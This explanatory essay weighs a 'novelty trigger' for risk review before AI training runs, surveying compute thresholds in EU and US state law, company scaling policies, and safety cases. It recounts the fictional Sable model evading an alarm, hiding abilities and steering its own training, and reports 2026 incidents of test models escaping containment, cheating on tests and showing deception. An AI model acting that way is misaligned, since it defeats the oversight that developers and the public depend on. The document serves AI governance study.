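# Algorithmic novelty as a trigger for risk review before AI training runs

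## What a review before training is, and why method might matter

A novelty trigger is a possible rule for governing artificial intelligence (AI). It would require a company to finish a risk assessment before training an AI model with a method that nobody had tried at that scale, however small the planned training run. Existing laws and company policies mostly select models for extra scrutiny by the amount of computation used in training, or by what the finished model can do. The argument for also considering the method is that an untested one might give a model abilities its makers did not plan for, or defeat safeguards they built for earlier models.

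### How a company trains a model

The models behind products such as ChatGPT are large networks of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training run is one continuous effort to build or improve a model by adjusting its parameters using data or tasks. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and an algorithm then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of programming. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. People then use the model, usually with its parameters frozen. But companies often put a model already in use through more reinforcement learning, and each such effort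 is also a training run.

Before pretraining begins, the company has to choose the network's architecture (how its layers connect and how many parameters they hold), assemble most of the data, pick the training algorithm and reserve the chips. Engineers can still change some things during training, such as the mix of data or the tasks for reinforcement learning. The architecture is much harder to change, because parameters learned in one network are of little use in a different one. A reviewer can therefore know the method and approximate size of the run before it starts, but can't yet test what the model will be able to do.

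The usual measure of size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. A rule of thumb gives a quick estimate for pretraining:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: two to process the token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 1 trillion parameters (10¹²) and 17 trillion tokens of text (1.7 × 10¹³), the product is 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁶ FLOP. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses an invented system with the same parameter count and training compute as an example. The rule leaves out reinforcement learning, which has to be counted separately. It also has no term for method, so two runs with the same number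 of parameters and tokens get the same figure even if one of them uses an untried technique.

### The trigger and the review

A trigger is the condition that makes a review compulsory. The review itself consists of the questions, the evidence and the decision whether to go ahead. The distinction matters because a poor measure of risk can still be a useful trigger. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) make this case for compute thresholds, which are fixed amounts of training compute above which legal or company duties apply. They call training compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk", but they recommend it as an initial filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, because a company can measure it easily and forecast it early. To decide whether a model needs more safety measures, they would rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are limits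 on what the model can do. They argue that limits on the likelihood and severity of harm would in principle be better still, if anyone could estimate those reliably.

Before a training run there is no model to test, so a capability threshold can apply only to a forecast. But the company does have a plan that states the compute, data and method. Compute thresholds use the planned compute. A novelty trigger would use the method, and would require a review when that method was untested at the scale of the run. The trigger would not determine whether the run was dangerous, and reviewers might well clear most of the runs it flagged.

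The review could be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe. Developers in nuclear power and aviation already write them. According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case must include its objectives, arguments and evidence, and the conditions under which it holds. Their main example is deciding whether to release a model, though they note that a safety case could also inform the decision to begin a training run, and that in some settings developers write one before building anything. Their example is hard to apply before training because it rests on an "inability argument" that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, since tests show that it lacks certain dangerous abilities. A company that has not yet trained the model would have to argue from smaller trial runs, earlier models or the strength of the containment around the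 run.

The example safety case also expires once the system outgrows an allowance for a year of better prompting and for further training, and the developer must then write a new one. The example measures further training as a share of pretraining compute, so a short run with an unfamiliar method might stay within the allowance and still change the model a great deal.

Here, a review before training is a risk assessment that the company finishes before a run begins. The phrase "pre-training review" can also mean a review of the pretraining stage, which is narrower. A run may consist entirely of reinforcement learning on a model whose pretraining ended months earlier, so a rule that covered only pretraining would miss any new method the company introduced later. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation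 should be required before "continuing" any reinforcement learning run with the most advanced models. That would extend review to reinforcement learning, though the review could come well after the run began.

### Why act before training

Companies have tended to schedule their checks after training begins. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared three developers' policies in an early version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists the typical times for evaluation as during training, before deployment and after deployment. If a model could do no harm until its release, a thorough examination just before release would be enough.

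But companies first use their models internally, to write code and run experiments, for example. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that no laws governed the security of these internal deployments. A model can also do harm before release if it is stolen. A trained model is a set of files, and whoever copies them can run it without the company's filters and monitoring, even if the company later decides not to release it. Engineers save versions of a model during training, so there may be something worth stealing before the run ends.

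Models can also do damage while still in development. Reinforcement learning and testing often involve letting a model run code and use software tools, and in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their enclosure and attacked another company. Two months later Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported another escape and pause. These incidents are good evidence that harm can come before release, but much weaker evidence for a novelty trigger, because Booth traces the July escape to models trying to cheat on a test and to a flaw in the enclosure, neither of which requires a new training method. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

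The enclosure, the monitoring and the protection of saved copies have to be in place when a training run begins. An architecture that makes the model's reasoning unreadable is also much easier to reconsider at the design stage than after months of training. The drawback of a review before training is that the company knows least then, whereas a check halfway through has a real model to examine, even if an unfinished one. For many runs, regular checks during training may provide most of the protection, but they help only if the model's abilities don't grow too much between checks. A company using a familiar method can judge that from past runs, but with an untested method it may be guessing.

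### The Sable scenario

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagine a run of this kind in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that building AI far more capable than humans would lead to human extinction. Its middle part is a story about a fictional company, Galvanic, and its model, Sable. AI in Context quotes the main passages in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes to a video retelling.

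Galvanic combines several advances in its AI, Sable. Sable has a long-term memory, and it performs better the more machines it runs on in parallel (a "parallel scaling law"). The book compares the result to 200,000 brains that share memories. Sable also does most of its reasoning in vectors (here, lists of 16,384 numbers) rather than in a human language. The parallel scaling techniques belong to a training method that "nobody has ever used before", and no one at Galvanic knows in advance what abilities Sable will have.

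The company sets Sable to work on mathematics problems for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI models. At a hundred vectors per second on each chip, the run produces a little over 1 trillion vectors. If each vector equalled one English word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need about 14,000 years to think as much.

Galvanic has about half a dozen techniques for keeping its models from escaping, and its staff have validated all of them on earlier models. During the long session Sable's reasoning drifts into something like a new language, with new content as well as new symbols, and the technique that should have raised an alarm fails to do so. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem in mathematics, but holds back to avoid attention. Galvanic plans to train Sable further the next day on its answers,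 and Sable shapes its work to influence that training. All of this happens inside the company, before any release. The failed alarm is the most relevant detail for a novelty trigger, because a safeguard that had passed its tests on older models stopped working on a model that reasoned differently.

The story is an illustration, not evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II*, a page of the book's online supplement, that the scenario "isn't a prediction", and that any one path becomes very unlikely after a handful of plausible choices. They claim that many different paths end in the same place. They explain in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* that they made Galvanic more cautious than most companies so that readers would not attribute the disaster to cynicism about the industry. In a companion answer, *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently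 careful?*, they assert that real companies already scale up their models massively without knowing where the critical thresholds are.

Critics have objected most to the size of the jump. One forum comment, *Why do I think the story involves a lot of discontinuity*, argues that a company would probably find a weak version of parallel scaling first and scale that up, because even a weak version would be useful. Its engineers would need to tune the method on small runs anyway, and could measure how performance grew with the number of machines. The commenter therefore thinks large unknown jumps are less likely, but does not conclude that the gentler path would be safe. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review, similarly objects that the story depends on a sharp leap, while recent progress has been fast but has "followed fairly predictable scaling laws". A scaling law is a fitted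 formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or compute. Yudkowsky replied that the book's arguments do not depend on a fast leap, and Collier disagrees.

Scaling laws only partly answer the worry. Researchers fit them to runs that share a method, and the question is whether they still hold when the method changes. The comment's point about small runs is harder to dismiss, since it describes a way to get the missing measurements before committing to a large run.

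A novelty trigger might also miss some dangerous training runs because they use nothing new. When AI in Context retold the story of Sable, it replaced Sable's unusual features with those of a more capable version of today's models, one that reasons in text and runs as many separate copies, and noted that a risky scenario does not need a major architectural breakthrough. If so, a novelty trigger could at best supplement other triggers.

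### Two claims to test

The argument for a novelty trigger depends on two claims about real training runs, and the story cannot establish either. The first is that compute thresholds miss runs like Galvanic's. Sable is an awkward example because its training run would probably cross a compute threshold by size alone. If each of 200,000 GPUs sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a reasonable working rate for the leading chips of 2024, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. The threshold would still fail to distinguish Sable from an ordinary model of equal size, so reviewers might rely on the safeguards that had worked before. A smaller company with a better method could reach similar abilities with far less compute and escape review. A rule that fixed one of these failures might not fix the other.

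The other claim is that people forecast the effects of new methods badly. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that history often moves in unpredictable bursts. They cite the atomic bomb of August 1945 and the arrival of ChatGPT in 2022, a year after experts had said that AI would not master human language soon. The bomb is a doubtful example because it surprised a public that knew nothing of the project, while the physicists who built it had tested one three weeks earlier. ChatGPT is more relevant, but we can't infer from outside experts' surprise what its developers expected, or how much of the advance came from new methods rather than more compute. Better evidence would be predictions that developers made before using a new method, compared with what the method then did. If that record showed that such forecasts usually fail, there would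 be more reason to review a novel run before it starts, but the reviewers would also have less to go on.

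## How laws use compute to select models for scrutiny

The European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois select AI models for extra scrutiny mainly by training compute. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁶ in the three states. A company that crosses it must take steps such as notifying a regulator, testing the model or publishing its safety practices. None of the four laws requires the company to get approval before training. The training method can matter under a few provisions, but none of them applies just because a method is new.

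### The European threshold

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and sets stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". A model falls into the stricter class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to measure, *Article 51* (European Commission) presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the preamble, *Recital 111* (European Commission) describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

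The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding, count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, not just pretraining compute. This includes compute used to generate training examples that the company later discards. Companies may leave out exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques. A company could therefore use a lot of compute to find a better training method, and only the run that used the method would count.

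Companies can estimate the total from parameters and tokens, or from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved

Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, the rate the Commission assumes in its examples, 20,000 of these chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about twelve days. The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error, so a company that estimated 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith might really use 1.17 × 10²⁵.

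Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies reserve chips well in advance, the guidelines advise them to estimate total compute before pretraining starts. The notice for a large run may therefore be due before training begins, which is the closest any of the four laws comes to a review before training. But the notice only has to give the compute estimate, to two significant figures, and explain how the company calculated it. The company doesn't have to describe the training method or wait for an answer.

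The main duties come later. Companies must evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties apply as soon as the model meets the compute threshold. A run planned for 10²⁶ FLOP at a steady pace would reach the threshold a tenth of the way through. The 200,000 H100 chips in the Sable example would reach it in a little over a day if they ran at half of peak speed.

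If the company later puts the model through reinforcement learning, the Commission still treats it as the same model. The company has to keep assessing the model's risks, and do so more thoroughly at regular intervals and "before key decisions". Starting a run with an untried method could reasonably count as a key decision, but the guidelines don't define the phrase.

A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice. *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes lighter evaluations at "trigger points" during development and a full risk assessment just before market release. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) lets companies define the trigger points themselves and suggests basing them on factors such as training compute, stage of development and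 user access. A company could add "any new architecture" to its list but doesn't have to.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

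### Exceptions to the European threshold

A company whose model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model doesn't belong in the stricter class. It has to show that the model's capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models, or that the model poses no systemic risk for some other reason. Planned safety measures don't count. The stricter duties continue while the Commission decides.

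The training method first enters the procedure here, because the Commission "strongly" advises companies to support their case with details of the architecture and training techniques, along with actual or forecast test results. Officials might therefore learn about a new method before a run, but only from a company seeking less scrutiny. If the Commission accepts the argument and the facts behind it later change substantially, the company must notify the Commission again. This would probably apply to a company that won an exemption for a weak model and then adopted a much more powerful training technique. The requirement comes closer than any other provision in the four laws to treating a change of method as a trigger, but it covers only companies that already have an exemption.

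The Commission can also move a model into the stricter class when its training compute is below the threshold, a step called designation. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It must conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and Annex XIII of the Act contains the criteria. The copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu lists seven:

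- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins such as cost, time or energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- test results, including the model's ability to learn new tasks, its autonomy, its scalability and the tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
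- the number of registered end-users

Neither architecture nor training method is on the list. The closest criterion is scalability, which might cover a model like Sable that improves with every extra machine. The European Commission has also said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. But these are properties of a finished model, and before training, officials could know only the planned parameters, data, compute, and types of input and output.

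Regulators would also have to find out about the model, and a company that stays below 10²⁵ FLOP has no duty to notify anyone. The AI Office can request technical documents, including a description of the architecture and training process, from the maker of any general-purpose model on the EU market, but training is normally over by the time a model reaches the market.

The Commission could add training method to Annex XIII without a new law, because Article 52 gives it the power to update the criteria. Even then, an untried method would only be evidence that a model might match the most advanced ones, and could not lead to designation on its own. An update doesn't seem imminent. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and postponed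 work on the systemic-risk criteria.

### The American laws

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. As Heim and Koessler (2024) describe in *Training Compute Thresholds*, the order required companies to notify the government of ongoing or planned work on models above this threshold, report how they protected the models from theft, and share the results of safety tests. It set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. This lower threshold is a useful precedent for a novelty trigger because it depended on the kind of training run a company planned, as well as the run's size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

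California's SB 53 followed in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training a model for which it intends to use that much compute. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

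A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it every year. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. A smaller frontier developer only has to publish basic facts about the model at release and report serious incidents.

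SB 53 requires companies to review their assessments and safeguards before they deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, but not before they decide to train one. The law does require large developers to follow their own frameworks, so if a company's framework promised a review of any training run that used an untried method, California could enforce that promise. Making the promise would still be voluntary, and the company could withdraw it by publishing a new framework with a justification.

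In March 2026, Governor Hochul signed amendments that made New York's RAISE Act similar to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The earlier version covered only models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amendments dropped the cost test and defined large developers by revenue instead of compute, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

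A run falls outside a cost test if a better method brings its cost below the threshold. A revenue test depends on the company's revenue, so a start-up with a powerful new method but little revenue avoids the heavier duties even if its run exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

Davis Polk's *New York joins California* lists the New York duties as filing disclosures, publishing risk management documents and reporting safety incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules. The department might use that power to require more detail about training methods, but it probably couldn't extend the law to smaller runs, because the statute sets the compute threshold.

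Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed in July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The duty to publish a framework starts in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law's definitions are "materially identical" to those in California and New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Companies have 72 hours to report a serious incident in Illinois and New York and 15 days in California, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

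Illinois differs most from the other two states by requiring large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes this contrast. An auditor could check whether a company had carried out the reviews it promised, including any it had tied to new methods.

SB 53 omits an approval step by design. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check the claims.

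By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must also recommend whether to update the state's definitions. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A definition based on method would do well on the first point, since a company chooses its architecture before training. It would do worse on the other two, because people can disagree about whether a technique is new, and outsiders can't easily see which technique a company is using.

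### The argument over compute

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds on similar practical grounds. A company can estimate compute before a training run, and a firm that rents out chips can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Runs that use more compute also cost more, so a high threshold spares small companies and universities. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, for the chips alone.

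They also argue that compute is related to risk. Scaling laws connect more compute to lower prediction error, lower error tends to bring better capabilities, and more capable models can do more harm, whether through misuse or because people rely on them more. They would use compute only as an initial filter to find models that deserve a closer look, because none of these links is exact.

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, disputes the first part of the chain in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. One example is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters. A year later, a version of Llama 3 with only 8 billion parameters outperformed it. The difference in compute was smaller than the parameter counts suggest,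 because Llama trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, Llama used about a fifth as much compute. A fivefold reduction within a year is still a serious problem for a threshold meant to last. Hooker prefers thresholds that change as the field does and combine compute with other measures.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the limited role they give compute. This is a good answer to complaints about false alarms, because a review can clear a large but harmless model. It is a much weaker answer to concerns about dangerous models below the threshold, because they don't get that review. The European Commission can designate such a model once it learns of it, but the three state laws have no equivalent. California's legislature did acknowledge in SB 53 that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future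 and might need further legislation.

Heim and Koessler's case is also weakest where a method is new. They argue that a company can't easily dodge a compute threshold because using less compute generally produces a less capable model, but they state that this holds "for a given model architecture and training algorithm". They accept that better methods will weaken the link between compute and risk, but expect this to happen gradually, giving regulators time to adjust. If they are right, updating the threshold every year or two might be enough. A novelty trigger would be more valuable if a single change of method could produce a large jump in capability.

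Their figures suggest that small amounts of compute can matter a great deal. When they wrote in 2024, fine-tuning typically used about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. They cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They nevertheless recommended counting only pretraining, partly because companies fine-tune a model so many times. Lawmakers in Europe and the three states chose to count the later stages too. This only partly solves the problem, because adding 1% to the total will rarely push a model over a threshold.

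### How many models the thresholds catch

A filter is useful only if it leaves regulators with a manageable number of models. The chairs of the European code of practice wrote in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had drafted the safety chapter assuming only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold.

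Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast much larger numbers in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They projected the growth of total training compute and divided it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of earlier years. Their 90% range for the end of 2028 is 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. The method assumes that spending keeps growing and that companies keep dividing compute in roughly the same way, so a shift towards many small runs, or a few enormous ones, would make the forecast inaccurate. For the American threshold, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful in 2026.

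Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that would cover only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year, which would keep the workload steady. But the threshold would rise as the biggest companies spent more, even if smaller runs were becoming more dangerous.

The same problem affects proposals to raise the fixed threshold. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. This would remove many ordinary models from the list, but it would also let a company with an unusually efficient method train a more powerful model without notifying anyone. Article 51 gives "algorithmic improvements" as a reason to adjust the threshold, and on their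 own those improvements are a reason to lower it.

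## What makes AI companies review a run

The state laws leave most decisions about risk assessment to the companies, so company policies mostly determine what triggers a review. Early policies tied assessments to growth in effective compute, which rises with better methods as well as more computation. Anthropic has since switched to triggers based on elapsed time, deployment and signs of dangerous capability. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a safety case for every reinforcement learning run with the most advanced models. None of these triggers requires a review just because a training method is new.

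### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods since a reference date. If a new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute, each operation in a run that uses it counts as ten.

In 2023 OpenAI drafted its Preparedness Framework, a policy for managing catastrophic risks. The company planned to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled, according to a forum summary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. Staff would fine-tune the model to bring out those capabilities, then test it with and without its safeguards. The draft set one risk threshold for releasing a model and another for training it further. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed this separation in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*.

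From October 2024, Anthropic required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements made after pretraining, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's shorter interval was safer. Its example is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which emerged over a fivefold increase in compute. Checking at every doubling of compute would place at least two checks within that range, while checking at every quadrupling might place only one.

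Suppose a company's last assessed model used 10²⁵ FLOP, and it now plans a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP with a method that needs a tenth of the compute for the same performance. The run would stay below the thresholds in all four laws. Its effective compute would be 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, double that of the earlier model. OpenAI's draft rule would therefore call for new tests by the end of the run, but Anthropic's fourfold rule would not.

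An effective-compute trigger is therefore already a partial novelty trigger. But it works only if the company knows the gain, which it can only estimate from small trials before a run. A method might also change how a model reasons without reducing the compute needed for training. The gain would then be 1, and the method would not change the effective-compute count.

Anthropic's time limit had practical problems too. The interval was originally three months, and the company once finished its tests three days late. Anthropic (2026) explained that it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. It also replaced a required safety margin, equal to a sixfold increase in scale, with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect capabilities. Its techniques could not support confident predictions, but it judged the risk minimal while capabilities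 improved fairly smoothly with scale. This past smoothness is a weaker reason for confidence when a method is untested, because nobody has yet seen how capabilities grow with scale under that method.

### Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic now separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls flexibility the new version's fundamental design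 principle and says the change broke promises that many people had relied on.

Under Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, with no interval based on effective compute. The report covers every publicly deployed model and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either by acting against its developers' intentions or by automating research. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks.

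A training run that uses a new method would not set off any of these triggers until Anthropic had deployed the resulting model, at least internally, and judged it much more capable or more dangerous. That judgement is hard even with familiar methods. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective assessments than it would like.

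One of Anthropic's commitments could apply earlier. It applies if Anthropic has developed, or will "imminently" develop, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. Anthropic would then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, and would delay development if necessary. A company like the fictional Galvanic might fit that description if it had forecast what its new method would do.

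The definition of "highly capable" makes this less likely, however. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automated research. To illustrate the second test, Anthropic describes a normal period in which compute triples and algorithmic efficiency triples, for a ninefold gain in effective compute. Twice that rate of progress would mean an 81-fold gain in the same period:

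9 × 9 = 81 = 3 (compute) × 27 (methods)

If compute still only tripled, better methods would have to supply the other factor of 27. A single extraordinary technique could in principle do that. But Anthropic would count the jump only if automated research had plausibly caused much of it, so a breakthrough with little contribution from AI would not meet this test.

The rest is discretionary. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions about developing models, and the company can pause whenever it sees fit. The officer could demand a review of an untried method, but the policy does not require the officer to do so.

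Outsiders might not learn about the method either, because Anthropic may redact details of its training from public reports. It must show the full version to external reviewers if a heavily redacted report covers a highly capable model, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for a review. The reviewers still can't publish proprietary details such as the architecture.

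Google DeepMind also relied on signs of capability in the plans quoted by *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison. When a model reached an "alert threshold", internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council would review and approve a response plan. Such a threshold can flag a small model as easily as a large one, but only once there is a model to test.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

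OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its policy for complying with the law, takes its scope from Californian and European definitions, and therefore mostly from their compute thresholds. It covers released models and, for the risk that a model evades oversight, some that OpenAI uses only internally. Under EU rules, OpenAI reconsiders its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise them if post-training changes a model's capabilities. A new reinforcement learning method could well change those capabilities, but the revision would come after the run.

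Then, in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls that isolated them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to target it. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI explained in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had reduced the models' safeguards to test the full extent of their hacking ability.

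OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the response. OpenAI immediately paused the use of its most advanced models in research jobs that could run code or reach the internet through tools, then let the jobs resume one at a time as it secured them. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. On 7 August it concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, and it extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

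OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two-week pause ended, while staff carried out smaller training runs and tests to see how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. This was effectively a review before training, and it shows that a company can delay a major run to gather evidence. An incident and signs of dangerous capability caused the delay. OpenAI does not link it to a new training method in its account.

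In late September OpenAI paused training again, this time on its newest models. Ifeng's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the decision to a growing number of reports of AI agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly.

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to overstep the limits of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). An ordinary pre-release check caught these problems, but only after OpenAI had trained the model and run it internally,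 at least for tests.

Training later resumed under tighter containment. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described training models offline and using the company's strongest models to search for ways out of the training environments. Since November, OpenAI has also been able to halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet. These measures limit the damage from a model's surprising behavior whether or not anyone predicted it, so they are valuable for untested methods too.

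### Safety cases for reinforcement learning

OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases on the same day as the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses safety cases for deploying a system, but OpenAI applies them to a model that is still changing, so evidence that holds at the start of a run may not hold at the end. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

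The guidelines apply to starting a run as well as continuing one, according to Bu, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a detailed summary on a Chinese financial news site. Bu lists three areas in which the safety case needs evidence:

- **Alignment training.** The team checks its training data and scoring procedures, and uses AI agents to find and repair tasks that a model could cheat on. It also tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour to suit them.
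- **Containment.** The team secures both the enclosure in which the model works and the research systems around it, and keeps attacking them to find weaknesses. It stores tamper-proof records of what the agents do, so that investigators can later reconstruct an incident.
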